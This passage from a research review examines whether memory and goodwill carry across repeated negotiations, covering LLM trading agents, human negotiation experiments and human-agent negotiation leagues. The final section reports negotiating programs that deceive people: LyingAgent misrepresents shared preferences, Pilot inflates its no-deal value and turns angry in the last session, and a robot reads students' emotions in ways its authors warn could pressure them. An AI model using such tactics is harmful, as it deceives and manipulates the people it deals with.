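A model can also get good prices without improving from one order to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored a poor 1.421 on repeat orders, yet it captured 81% of the bargaining range on average, more than any other model. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview captured 71%. A principal who cares about total spending might prefer the better bargainer even if it learns nothing between orders.

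### When a good price is misleading

The best price so far is a poor benchmark when the supplier is a swindler with an inflated floor. For the item with an honest floor of ¥101.27, such a supplier might not sell below about ¥152. An agent that bargains it down from ¥170 to ¥155 would record steady improvement and still pay far too much. The agent can't detect this from its notes on that supplier, but it might from a competitor's quote.

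Other swindlers in the simulation have the same price floor as honest suppliers but deliver only 60% to 70% of the goods. If 65% of the goods arrive, an agreed price of ¥105 per unit becomes about ¥162 per unit delivered. A record of agreed prices alone would make this supplier look like one of the best.

The agents often went back to suppliers that cheated them. Of their 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and item that the agent had dealt with at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of completed sessions late in the year than early on. Fan and colleagues point out that the agent receives no message identifying which supplier sent a bad batch, so it has to investigate and write down what it finds.

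*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) introduces TACTIC, an agent that records what its counterparts deliver as well as what they promise. In the paper's simulation, six countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade. A country can sign a valid agreement and still deliver too little, because it has limited capacity and other customers. TACTIC keeps a profile of each counterpart. If a delivery falls short, fixed rules lower that counterpart's reliability score, however cooperative its messages were. TACTIC may then choose another partner in later plans.

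Such a score can be unfair to an honest counterpart. A country may fall short because other countries ordered more than it could produce, which is weak evidence of whether it meant to keep its promise. But the likely shortfall still matters to a buyer who needs the goods, whatever the cause.

### TACTIC with and without its memory

Kong and colleagues also compared TACTIC with a version that they reset between runs. They had each version play 20 runs in a row and repeated the series three times. Each run covered five simulated years, with negotiations once a year. The score, from 0 to 100, combines growth, unemployment, inflation, the trade balance and progress towards trade targets.

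| Version | Average score, runs 1–3 | Average score, runs 18–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory kept between runs | 58.2 | 73.2 |
| Memory reset between runs | 58.4 | 65.2 |

The version with memory improved by 15 points and finished 8 points ahead of the version whose memory was reset between runs. The 15 points overstate the effect of memory, because the reset version also improved by almost 7 points. Its improvement must have had another cause, such as easier later runs or chance.

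The reset version still kept its memory of earlier years within the same run, so it isn't equivalent to a bounded delegate whose memory is cleared after every deal. Such a delegate might have done worse.

The 8 points also combine the effects of several kinds of memory, because the reset removes TACTIC's records of past deals, its counterpart profiles and its general lessons about strategy. One of Kong and colleagues' examples shows how hard these are to separate. TACTIC's country first tried to sell more vehicles to a neighbour, which refused. In a later run, it offered a smaller deal on machinery with a limited tariff cut, and the neighbour signed. TACTIC may have learned something about this neighbour, or only that modest requests work better.

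In a different test, Kong and colleagues added TACTIC's components one at a time. Counterpart modelling raised the score from 55.3 to 59.0, but they warn that such gains may depend on the order in which they added them. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a much older model than those in the shopkeeping test. Kong and colleagues also designed the agent and the simulation together, so the simulation may suit this kind of memory unusually well.

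### Six parties who meet again

*EvolveMAS* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in a game where the same six parties negotiate over several issues in every session. After each session, the agents write down strategies and descriptions of their partners for future use. Wu and colleagues removed this knowledge in half of the conditions. They also varied whether the negotiating agent or a separate model kept notes during a session. The table gives the share of 50 sessions in which all six parties accepted at least one proposal.

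| | Without knowledge from earlier sessions | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps its own notes | 24% | 46% |
| Separate model keeps the notes | 74% | 86% |

Knowledge from earlier sessions helped in both rows, but better notes during the session helped more. With a separate note-keeper, the gain from earlier sessions was only six sessions out of 50, which could be chance because Wu and colleagues ran each condition once. Unanimity on the final proposal even fell slightly in that setup, from 48% to 46%, whereas it rose from 16% to 34% when agents kept their own notes.

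These figures measure agreement rather than how much each party gained, so an agent that learned to give in sooner would raise them. The comparison may also understate the effect of a full reset, because the design lets some notes persist between sessions even without the strategies and partner descriptions. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts the same game so that trust formed in one session can affect decisions in the next.

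Wu and colleagues also ran a bargaining task between buyers and sellers, which is closer to the monthly trade. When a separate model kept the notes, the score was 0.714 with knowledge from earlier sessions and 0.687 without it. When agents kept their own notes, the score was 0.697 with that knowledge and 0.698 without it. The larger difference is about the same size as the variation in scores within a single run, so the results show no clear benefit.

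### One merchant's history and everyone else's

None of these experiments separates knowledge of a particular counterpart from practice with others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *SPAR*, using real customers, although their agent was selling rather than haggling over a price. The agent contacted merchants on 1688, a Chinese wholesale platform, and often needed several conversations to win a sale.

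The agent has two memories. One records what happened in each conversation with a particular merchant and what to try next. The other is a playbook of sales tactics, which the agent updates after conversations with all merchants. For each tactic, it estimates the chance of success as

(1 + successes) / (2 + attempts)

A new tactic starts at 0.5, and one that has worked three times out of four scores 4/6, or 0.67. The agent doesn't count results it attributes to outside causes, such as a merchant's budget cut. Two tactics that passed the test were mentioning earlier conversations and offering a trial to hesitant merchants.

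Zhang and colleagues tried several versions on more than 30,000 merchants each. For every 1,000 sales made by the same language model with no memory or playbook, the other versions would have made:

- 1,101 with the playbook but no memory of the merchant
- 1,126 with memory of the merchant but no playbook
- 1,158 with both

Adding merchant memory to the playbook therefore raised sales by about 5%, and adding the playbook to merchant memory raised them by about 3%. Their benefits partly overlap, since the separate gains add up to more than the gain from using both. Merchant memory also saved more time, with the agent needing 11.2% fewer conversations than the plain model when it had only merchant memory and 6.3% fewer when it had only the playbook.

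In this test, the agent's memory of a merchant mostly covers conversations about one sale, which end when the merchant buys or finally declines. This report counts those conversations as a single session, so even a bounded delegate could remember them until the deal was done. The playbook is what carries over from one deal to the next, and it comes from many merchants rather than one. A company could update it centrally, as Drexler proposes, and give it to a new delegate that has never dealt with the merchant.

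## Human negotiators: does goodwill from one deal pay in the next?

Renting erased the memory of the league's programs between deals. Researchers can't do that with people, but they can change whom a person faces next. If someone who was treated badly in one deal then bargains harder only against the same counterpart, the effect is specific to that relationship, and replacing either negotiator might end it. If they bargain harder against strangers too, the cause is a mood or habit that they carry into every later deal. A principal choosing between keeping the same negotiator and sending a new delegate needs to know which it is, and whether goodwill helps in later deals at all.

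### Measuring how a deal felt

Besides a price, a seller may come away from a deal trusting the buyer or feeling humiliated. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, in *What do people value when they negotiate*, call these social and emotional consequences the subjective value of a negotiation. They asked 103 people, including students, members of the public and professional negotiators, what had mattered to them in recent negotiations. The answers fell into 20 categories, which specialists sorted into four groups: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. Curhan and colleagues built a questionnaire from these groups.

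The version used in *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* (Townsend, Kray and Delecourt, 2026) has 13 statements, each rated on a seven-point scale of agreement. One is that the negotiation made the person trust the counterpart, and another is that the person lost face. Only three concern the relationship, and four concern the negotiator's view of themselves. A seller can therefore score highly by trusting the buyer or by feeling brilliant. Trust in this buyer is no use in a deal with anyone else, but the seller takes the feeling of brilliance into the next negotiation with any counterpart.

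Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate in two rounds. Those who reported more subjective value after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterparts, even after accounting for first-round economic results. In the monthly trade, if two sellers both got 53 in January but one enjoyed the talks and the other resented them, the finding suggests that the first will tend to do better in February. Subjective value also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, while economic results did not.

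Good feelings from one negotiation could plausibly help in the next. In the earlier paper, Curhan and colleagues suggest that rapport makes people share more information the next time, which helps them find trades that benefit both sides. A negotiator who enjoyed the first round may also try harder in the second.

But the finding is a correlation, because the researchers didn't manipulate how the negotiators felt. Being calm and well prepared might lead a seller both to enjoy January's talks and to do well in February. Two people who get on might also have pleasant and profitable talks both times. Controlling for January's price removes these differences only as far as they affected that price, and one price is a poor measure of skill. Townsend and colleagues (2026), who rely on the result, also describe it as a correlation. There doesn't seem to be a published replication.

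Good feelings from one deal can hurt a negotiator in the next when the counterpart is new. MIT Sloan's *Why Trump's pride in his negotiating ability may be backfiring* (2017) describes an experiment in which Becker and Curhan had business students negotiate four times in a row, with a different counterpart each time. The better the students felt after one negotiation, the worse they did in the next. Pride explained this among the men but not among the women. Curhan's explanation is that people who credit a good deal to their own skill become less vigilant.

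Some of this pattern could be luck, since an unusually good deal will usually be followed by a more ordinary one. But Becker and Curhan saw the same pattern among employees who bargained over fuel prices, and MIT News' *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction* adds that it had disappeared by the next day. Luck would produce the pattern even with a day between deals, so pride is the better explanation there. Because the effect faded within a day, pride should matter little to a seller and buyer who meet once a month.

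### Assigning good and bad treatment at random

Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, randomly assigned how well a counterpart would seem to treat each person, which avoided the problem of correlation. They argue that people do "relational accounting", using their feelings to keep a rough tally of who owes whom. People feel gratitude when they owe the other person and anger when the other person owes them.

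In the first experiment, 82 business students each believed that another student was dividing $5 between them. In fact, a computer program gave each participant either $2.60 or 10 cents. The students rated their feelings and then played a recruiter negotiating a job offer. They could see from an identification number whether the candidate was the person who had supposedly divided the $5 or someone else. Mislin and colleagues stopped the experiment after each student's first demand, which could be worth up to 5,200 points to the student.

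| Average first demand | After $2.60 | After 10 cents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same counterpart | 4,034 | 4,564 | +530 |
| Different counterpart | 4,484 | 3,998 | −486 |

Mislin and colleagues predicted that bad treatment would raise students' demands only when they faced the same counterpart again. Their main test compares how much bad treatment changed demands on the same counterpart with how much it changed demands on a stranger. The gap of 1,016 points is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but almost half of it arises because students who had received 10 cents asked a stranger for less, which the theory doesn't predict.

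The 530-point difference against the same counterpart is weaker evidence by itself. It is about half a standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.10.

The students' feelings didn't explain their demands well either. Those who felt warmer towards their counterpart asked for somewhat less (a correlation of −0.29), but the link between anger and higher demands was not significant. Mislin and colleagues had also expected feelings to account for the effect of the $5 split on demands, but the results didn't support this. Many students opened with the highest possible demand, regardless of how their counterpart had treated them.

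### A full negotiation, with a chance to cheat

The second experiment had 86 pairs, but technical faults spoiled 16 of them. In each pair, the candidate first received either $2.60 or 5 cents from a program posing as a person, while the recruiter did an unrelated task and knew nothing about the split. The two then had 15 minutes to agree on five terms of a job, using offers and a menu of ready-made messages. Every 1,000 points earned was worth $1. Each person would get 3,000 points without a deal, and the best deals were worth 17,000 points to the pair.

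After the candidate and recruiter agreed on a deal, the candidate received a rival offer worth 200 points (20 cents) more. Accepting it meant breaking the deal and leaving the recruiter with 3,000 points.

| Average result | Same, after $2.60 | Same, after 5 cents | Different, after $2.60 | Different, after 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's first demand | 8,753 | 10,900 | 9,547 | 9,694 |
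| Cooperative or positive messages | 86% | 76% | 65% | 81% |
| Competitive or negative messages | 9% | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| Joint value of the agreed terms | 15,011 | 13,612 | 12,976 | 14,976 |
| Final gap between the two sides | 1,279 | 2,918 | 2,082 | 3,388 |

The clearest result is in the first demands. Candidates who believed they were facing the person who had given them 5 cents asked for 2,147 points more than those who believed they were facing a generous one. That difference is about one standard deviation and would also be significant on a two-tailed test. Against strangers, the difference was only 147 points, but the gap between the two differences falls just short of significance (p = 0.07).

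The experiment had no neutral treatment, so it can't show directly whether kindness helped or meanness hurt. Candidates who faced strangers offer a rough comparison. They asked for about 9,620 on average, 870 more than candidates who faced a generous counterpart and 1,280 less than those who faced a mean one, so gratitude and resentment probably both played a part.

Mislin and colleagues also predicted that badly treated candidates would break more deals. Eleven of 15 did, compared with nine of the 19 who had been lucky in the split and so had reason to be grateful. This difference is not significant even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.12), though with so few pairs the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The overall rate is more striking, since 20 of the 34 candidates who thought they knew their counterpart broke their word for 20 cents.

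The badly treated candidates sent the same counterpart about twice the share of competitive and negative messages, but this difference also falls short of significance (p = 0.06, one-tailed). The candidates' feelings predicted their messages better than the split itself did, and in this case they accounted for part of the split's effect.

The final gap between the two sides' earnings was wider after bad treatment, by 1,639 points with the same counterpart and 1,306 with a stranger. Mislin and colleagues count this as support for their theory because only the first difference was statistically significant. But the two differences are similar in size, so they give little reason to think that candidates were retaliating against the person who had treated them badly.

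After good treatment, negotiators reached deals with a joint value 1,399 points higher with the same counterpart (p = 0.06, one-tailed) but 2,000 points lower with a stranger. The result with strangers resembles Becker and Curhan's finding that people tend to rebound with a new partner after a disappointing deal, but it could also be chance.

### Did the $2.60 pay for itself?

The averages from the second experiment allow a rough answer to the question of whether goodwill pays. With the same counterpart, and after counting broken deals, pairs earned 12,321 points following good treatment and 10,600 following bad. Combining these totals with the final gaps gives:

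- after $2.60, about 6,800 points for the candidate and 5,520 for the recruiter
- after 5 cents, about 6,760 for the candidate and 3,840 for the recruiter

A recruiter whom the candidate remembered as generous earned about 1,680 points more, or $1.68. The candidate earned almost the same either way. Mislin and colleagues conclude that resentful candidates hurt their counterparts without gaining anything themselves.

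Giving $2.60 instead of 5 cents would have cost the recruiter $2.55. That generosity would not have paid for itself in one later deal, but it would have in two if the goodwill lasted that long. The experiment took about an hour, so it can't show whether anyone would still feel grateful or angry a month later.

### Hard bargaining and the next deal

Toughness has drawbacks, as generosity does. Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014), in *Winning a battle but losing the war*, had 88 pairs of business students in Israel negotiate the sale of a factory. The seller could get 17 million shekels elsewhere, and the buyer could build a new factory for 25 million. Maaravi and colleagues told about a third of the buyers to make the first offer and to make it extreme. These buyers paid 19.92 million on average, while the others paid about 21.55 million.

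Afterwards, the sellers rated how willing they were to deal with the same buyer again. Those who had faced an extreme opening offer averaged 3.56 out of 5, compared with about 4.2 for the rest, a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The extreme offer reduced willingness only through the worse price and the seller's view of it. These sellers seem to have minded doing badly more than being pushed, so a buyer who gets a low price but lets the seller feel successful may lose little goodwill.

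A rating of 3.56 is still above the middle of the scale, and a hard bargainer can lose some repeat business and still gain more overall. Compared with building a factory, which was their alternative to a deal, the tough buyers gained 5.08 million and the gentle ones 3.45 million. If a gentle buyer always gets a second deal on the same terms, its total gain is 6.90 million, and a tough buyer does better on average as long as it gets a second deal at least 36% of the time. This assumes that the second price is no worse, but the candidates in Mislin and colleagues' experiment opened much higher against someone who had treated them badly.

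In their second study, Maaravi and colleagues looked at a market with limited time and several possible partners. Extreme opening offers lowered total profit in that market because more talks failed and the rest took longer.

O'Connor, Arnold and Burris (2005) found that people who fail to agree in one negotiation tend to do worse in the next. People might benefit from DreamTeam109Agent's rule of accepting more outcomes after a bad session.

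A reputation for toughness can hurt a negotiator even with counterparts who have never met them. Maaravi and colleagues report that in experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, which gave people made-up reputations, experienced negotiators usually earned more than inexperienced ones but lost this advantage when they had a reputation for toughness. A counterpart who expects a tough negotiator may hide information and bargain competitively, which makes it harder for the negotiator to use their skill.

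Other evidence favors a reputation for toughness. *Getting to less* (Hart and Schweitzer, 2020) lists experiments in which assertive negotiators got better terms, including one by Roth and Schoumaker (1983) in which they did so because of a reputation for strictness. Kreps and Wilson's seller likewise profits when buyers believe that it never gives way. A tough reputation may help when the two sides are only dividing a fixed sum, and hurt when they have to share information to find a good trade.

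### Effort after the agreement

A deal's value also depends on how people carry it out. Hart and Schweitzer give the example of a homeowner who gets a painter to lower the price and discovers months later that the painter used poor paint. They tested whether haggling itself reduces effort.

In the first experiment, 211 people agreed on a wage with an employer, who was really a member of the research team following a script. Some could negotiate, and most of them settled at or near 250 points. The others received a fixed offer of 250. Everyone then had up to seven minutes to count the letter "e" in strings of text. Each correct answer earned the employer 5 points and the worker nothing extra.

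Workers who had negotiated their wage got 24.7 strings right on average, while those with a fixed wage got 34.2, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The negotiators also gave up sooner, after 218 seconds compared with 273. The 9.5-string difference cost the employer about 47 points, so negotiating would have had to cut the wage by almost a fifth to make up for it.

In a second experiment, 162 people wrote short essays instead. Those who had negotiated wrote 96 words on average, compared with 133 for the others. In both experiments, negotiating made people see more conflict between their own interests and the employer's, and this perception statistically accounted for much of the drop in effort. In four more experiments, Hart and Schweitzer found similar harm when people negotiated face to face and when a deal could benefit both sides, and tiredness did not explain the effect.

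These results compare negotiating with not negotiating, so they don't show what memory is worth. They do suggest that a settled relationship can help, because a buyer and seller who agree on 53 after two or three messages avoid most of the haggling and perhaps some of the resentment that comes with it.

How much goodwill matters depends on what the negotiators trade. A buyer can inspect a crate of standard parts on delivery, but has to trust a painter or a consultant to work hard. Hart and Schweitzer named this difference the "economic relevance of relational outcomes". George Mason University's *How Negotiators Should Decide Whether to Play Nice or Rough* (2022) gives the example of a resentful new employee who slacks off or leaves work early.

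Expressing anger seems to do similar harm. Hart and Schweitzer cite studies in which people trusted an angry counterpart less afterwards and were more likely to abandon the deal for a better offer. Mislin and colleagues had predicted the same of candidates who received 5 cents but could not confirm it.

### Giving up too much for the relationship

Curhan, Neale and colleagues (2008) found in *Relational accommodation in negotiation* that concern for the relationship can also lower the joint economic value of a deal. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu recall O. Henry's story of a poor couple who each sell their most treasured possession to buy the other a gift, and so make both gifts useless.

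In the earlier trading game, for example, a considerate pair might stop after swapping ten units each because neither wants to seem greedy. They would then miss out on 60 of the 100 they could have gained because of their goodwill, even though both might leave happy and look forward to the next session.

Negotiators who earn more goodwill don't always get worse deals. Townsend and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 ratings from 231 business students, who negotiated with randomly assigned partners over ten weeks. The students rated women higher than men on trust, fairness and listening, yet men and women did equally well economically. The students were willing to work again with 94.4% of the women and 91.9% of the men.

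The students could see their partners, so stereotypes might explain these ratings. Townsend and colleagues therefore studied 1,030 anonymous negotiations by online chat. People still liked female partners slightly more, again with no difference in points. In a separate test, readers of the chats couldn't guess the negotiators' gender better than chance. People can evidently create goodwill through the way they bargain, without giving up points.

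Townsend and colleagues suggest that being liked may lead to more negotiations and eventually to higher earnings, but they did not follow the same pairs into later deals. Willingness to deal again was above 90% for both men and women, so there was little repeat business to lose in this setting.

### How much is there to learn about one counterpart?

Goodwill is one reason to keep the same negotiator, and knowledge is another. How much a negotiator can learn about a counterpart depends on how consistently people bargain. One can think of the price in the monthly trade as a sum:

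price = overall average + seller's usual effect + buyer's usual effect + effect of this pairing + luck

Suppose the average price is 53. This seller usually gets 1 more than other sellers, and this buyer usually pays 2 more than other buyers, so we would expect them to settle at 56. With each other, they tend to settle at 53, which is 3 lower. Any seller who has dealt with this buyer could report that it pays 2 more than most, but the 3-point difference can be learned only from this pair's past deals.

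Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues (2008) found in *Are some negotiators better than others?* that individual differences explained 46% of objective performance. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, people performed at a similar level from one negotiation to the next, and those with a positive attitude and high expectations tended to do well. The 46% figure suggests that a negotiator can learn a lot about a counterpart, but that much of it would be the same for everyone who meets that person.

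The effect of a pairing is hard to measure because when the same two people negotiate repeatedly, each session changes the next. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, solved this with twins. One twin from each family negotiated with a series of counterparts, while the other twins negotiated elsewhere in matching pairs. If Anna gets an unusually low price from Ben, and Anna's twin also gets one from Ben's twin, the pairing is a likely reason.

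Negotiators in this experiment divided a fixed amount, and the pairing explained more of the variation in their economic results than individual differences did. For subjective value, however, individual differences explained more than twice as much as the pairing. The two studies therefore differ on how much economic results depend on the individual, perhaps partly because the exercises differed.

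The twins had no shared history with each other's counterparts, so the pairing effect exists before anyone has learned anything. A negotiator who stays on from deal to deal could notice the effect and adjust. But if a principal sends a new copy of the same software every month, each copy is in much the same position as the twins and would probably get the same low price from the same buyer. The principal could see this in a list of past prices.

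People's behaviour in negotiations is more consistent than their earnings might suggest. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023) had each person in a group of four negotiate with the other three. People behaved much the same with every partner. Different partners also behaved somewhat similarly towards the same person, and the two sides of a pair tended to act alike. A seller who finds a buyer aggressive may therefore be seeing the buyer's habits, or partly a response to the seller's own behaviour.

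Some of these habits come from lasting traits. In *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein combined many studies and found that all three predict negotiation outcomes, contrary to a long-standing view that individual differences hardly matter. *From Preparation to Performance* (2025) adds that conscientious people plan more and get better results for themselves when an experiment gives them a chance to prepare. A note that a buyer always comes prepared would therefore be useful even to a delegate that has never met the buyer.

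### Which effects need the same two people?

Pride and the after-effects of failed talks stay with the negotiator who experienced them, so a new delegate would arrive without either. This helps the principal, at least when the next deal follows within hours.

Gratitude and resentment depend on whom the counterpart holds responsible. In both of Mislin and colleagues' experiments, an identification number was enough for participants to connect someone with an earlier division of money. The recruiters in the second experiment had never divided any money, so the candidates who asked them for more were punishing them, because of their numbers, for something they hadn't done. A firm that gives each delegate its own name may escape resentment over last month's deal, but may also lose the gratitude. A cynical firm could keep a delegate after a generous deal and replace it after a harsh one.

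Reputation requires even less continuity, since the counterpart only has to believe that it applies to the negotiator.

Effort after a deal is different because it depends on the person who does the work. In Hart and Schweitzer's experiments, the same person negotiated the wage and did the counting. A company whose sales software haggles with a customer may avoid the problem if its warehouse staff never hear about it, but a self-employed painter has to do both the haggling and the painting.

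The link between subjective value and later results is the hardest to explain. It requires both people to return if it comes from trust, but only one if it comes from confidence or skill, although Becker and Curhan's results suggest that confidence can backfire with a stranger. An experiment could separate these explanations by replacing one negotiator with a colleague from the same organisation after the first round and telling the other side about the change. None of the experiments described here included such a replacement, though it is the closest human equivalent to sending a new delegate for each deal.

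## People who meet the same artificial negotiator again

The students in Mislin and colleagues' experiments asked for more from a counterpart who had treated them badly, but they believed the counterpart was a person. A firm that negotiates through software can earn goodwill only if people remember how the software treated them and feel goodwill toward software at all. Researchers have tested this by having people negotiate with the same program several times in a row.

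### Three sessions with one program

ANAC's human-agent league began in 2017 with a single ten-minute negotiation, so a program lost nothing if people disliked it afterwards. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) reports that each program faced 25 people. After negotiating, they rated how satisfied they were with the deal, how much they liked their opponent and whether they would negotiate with it again, and these three ratings together make up a program's likeability. The top scorer, LyingAgent, misled people into thinking that both sides wanted the same items, so that it looked generous when it gave up things it hardly valued. It beat the organisers' baseline program by 9.64 points.

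The next league gave people a chance to retaliate. In *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019), each person had three seven-minute negotiations with a single program. The two sides divided 14 items of four kinds. Both cared most about the same six items but differed over two of the other kinds, so a good trade could benefit both. Ten submitted programs and the baseline each negotiated with about 25 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The main analyses cover 240 people. The organisers gave prizes only for total points, reasoning that a disliked program would do worse in later sessions.

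The programs averaged 24.8 points in the first session, 26.7 in the second and 25.9 in the third, so there was no general decline. But individual programs' scores changed a lot. The winner, Equalist, scored 24.5, then 36.1, then about 29, for a total of 89.7 against an average of 77.0. It offered people a very good deal in the first session, asked for one in return in the second, and bargained hard in the third.

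Equalist gave up little by doing the favour, as its first score was only 0.3 below the average program's and its second was 9.4 above. Mell and colleagues suggest that people remember owing a favour but have trouble keeping track of its size.

Across all the programs, people gave lower likeability ratings to those that outscored them by more and higher ratings to those with which they had made more points in total. Larger leads went with lower ratings mainly when the pair had found good trades. When they hadn't, the regression shows people liking a program more as its lead grew, though the paper's discussion describes this as no relationship. People who miss a good trade may not realise that they are losing, or they may mind an unequal split less when there was little to share. These are correlations, so it is unclear whether losing made people dislike a program or disliking it changed how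 they bargained.

Total likeability ranged from 12.2 to 17.7 out of 21, and the baseline scored 15.8. The organisers collected ratings after every session but published only the totals. The published results therefore don't show how the trade-off changed from one session to the next, or whether people liked Equalist less after it asked them to return its favour.

### Borrowing and repaying

The league runs on IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), a web platform where a person and a program exchange offers, ready-made messages and displays of emotion. A program can ask for a favour in one session and repay it in a later one. Business schools teach this tactic as "favours and ledgers", where the ledger is an informal tally of who owes whom.

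IAGO's baseline program asks for a favour early and uses it to claim one valuable item. Chawla and Lucas (2020), in *Pilot*, describe a more ambitious version, which won the 2020 league. Pilot uses favours as follows:

1. It sends messages about building value for both sides, because earlier contests suggested that asking selfish people for favours can backfire.
2. It gets the person to reveal some preferences before it asks for anything.
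3. If the person grants the favour, it proposes a complete deal that greatly benefits itself.
4. To repay the favour, it starts from a reasonable offer and gives up three more items.

Pilot shows moderate emotions in the first two sessions and anger at rejected offers in the third. The third session is the last, so Pilot has no later one to protect, and it behaves much like players who cheat in the final round of a repeated game. If the person asks what it would get without a deal, it gives a figure one and a half times the true one. Chawla and Lucas report no scores, so it isn't clear how much the favours contributed to its win.

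### Do favours create value?

The main test used Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade coloured chips to get closer to a goal. In *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch), 167 people each played five rounds with a program they knew was artificial. In the first four rounds, the program made an offer and the person accepted or refused it. The table lists the person's points first and the program's second.

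| | Person accepts | Person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 3 | 1 and 32 | 2 and 8 |
| Rounds 2 and 4, if the program makes a good offer | 32 and 1 | 8 and 2 |
| Rounds 2 and 4, if it makes a poor offer | 4 and 8 | 8 and 2 |

A person who accepts in round 1 gets 1 point less than by refusing, while the program gets 24 more. If the program reciprocates in round 2, each side has 33 points after two rounds, compared with 10 each if the person refuses both offers.

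Half of the programs asked for a favour with a message that included the line "I'll really owe you one", and the other half made the same offer with a neutral message. Within each half, some programs made good offers in rounds 2 and 4, and others made poor ones.

Only 73 people accepted the first offer. Among them, those the program had asked for a favour were more likely to reach the best combined result in rounds 3 and 4. If the program had broken its promise, people became much less likely to accept in round 3. Programs that made the same poor offers without promising anything lost less cooperation, so the offers alone can't explain the whole drop.

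Keeping the promise was probably worthwhile for the program. Repaying a favour leaves it with 1 point, compared with 2 if it makes a poor offer and the person refuses. Another favour is worth 24 points, so repaying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting one by more than 1/24, or about 4 percentage points. Most real favours take a larger sacrifice to return.

In the fifth round, the person made the offer and the program accepted any offer. Their combined score was 16 points without a trade and 32 with the best one. Deals averaged 25.03 points if the program had used the language of favours, and 22.19 if it had not. This held even for programs that never returned a favour, so goodwill can't be the whole explanation. Being asked for favours may have made people look for trades.

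People kept about 1.83 of those extra 2.84 points. Programs that had made good offers earlier received more in the last round than those that hadn't. So talk of favours seems to have increased the total, while earlier good offers affected the program's share of it.

In *Saying YES! The Cross-cultural Complexities of Favors and Trust in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues compared 146 people in India with American participants. In both countries, people rated the program that asked for favours and returned them highest for trust and fairness. After a betrayal, Americans accepted fewer offers. Indians showed no significant drop in acceptance, but they rated the program as less trustworthy. A firm that counted only completed deals would miss this loss of trust.

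These experiments show that people respond to how a program has treated them, at least within one sitting. But nobody switched the program halfway through, the way Mislin and colleagues switched their supposed human counterparts. People may have learned to distrust that particular program, or just to expect poor offers in the game.

### Learning to read one person's face

A program can also remember things about the person it negotiates with, rather than a debt. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026), 66 university students in Türkiye bargained with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each student practised for six minutes on a deal about groceries, then negotiated twice about a shared holiday. These two sessions lasted up to ten minutes each, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree.

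In both holiday sessions, the robot used the student's expressions to estimate how pleasant and how intense their emotion was. It used a fixed model in one session. In the other, it used a model that had trained on the student's face during practice and kept learning during the negotiation. About half of the students started with the fixed model.

The robot used these estimates to decide how much to demand:

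target = *t*² × (deadline part) + (1 − *t*²) × (behaviour part)

Here *t* is the share of the time that has passed. The behaviour part, which includes the student's expressions and offers, counts for 75% of the target at the halfway point and 19% when 90% of the time has passed. This part starts from the value of the robot's last offer. A positive change in the student's expression raises the target and a negative one lowers it.

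| | Fixed model | Learning model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's utility | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.022 (0.004 to 0.040) |
| Student's utility | 0.76 | 0.75 | −0.008 (−0.031 to 0.015) |
| Share of students' moves that were concessions | 28.1% | 37.4% | +9.35 percentage points (2.02 to 16.69) |

A concession here is an offer that is worse for the student and better for the robot than the student's previous offer. The gains are modest. When Keskin and colleagues compared only the first holiday sessions, the differences were smaller and their intervals included zero.

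It isn't clear whether the robot understood the students better or just got more out of them. Better understanding should help both sides find good trades, but the deals came no closer to the researchers' benchmark for a good joint outcome. The students didn't clearly lose either, since the interval for their result ranges from a loss larger than the robot's gain to a small gain. The students' extra concessions didn't statistically explain the robot's higher utility, so it isn't clear that the robot profited by wearing them down.

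There is also no direct evidence that the learning model estimated emotions more accurately. Its training labels came from the fixed model, and nobody independently measured what the students felt. Its estimates differed from the fixed model's mainly in intensity, which it rated higher for about three quarters of the students.

The robot adds the estimated change in pleasantness to the estimated change in intensity and treats any total of zero or more as positive. If a student's expression becomes 0.3 less pleasant but 0.5 more intense, the total is +0.2, which favors holding firm. A student who is getting angry could therefore make the robot less likely to concede.

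Even so, the students rated the learning robot higher for considering their emotions and for modelling their preferences accurately. The second rating is odd because both versions modelled preferences in the same way. The results suggest that the learning robot bargained slightly more effectively and also made people feel better understood. Keskin and colleagues warn that such a robot could pressure people who are tired or frustrated, and they recommend asking for consent and telling people how it uses their expressions.

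The learning model carried what it learned about a face from the grocery session to the holiday session, a small case of persistent memory. But the study didn't include a version that forgot the practice session, so it can't show how much of the 0.022 depended on remembering it. Keskin and colleagues plan longer studies to find out whether such a model stays useful as a buyer and seller keep meeting. A principal would find this memory hard to inspect because it is stored in a neural network rather than in notes.

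### What past bargaining makes people allow

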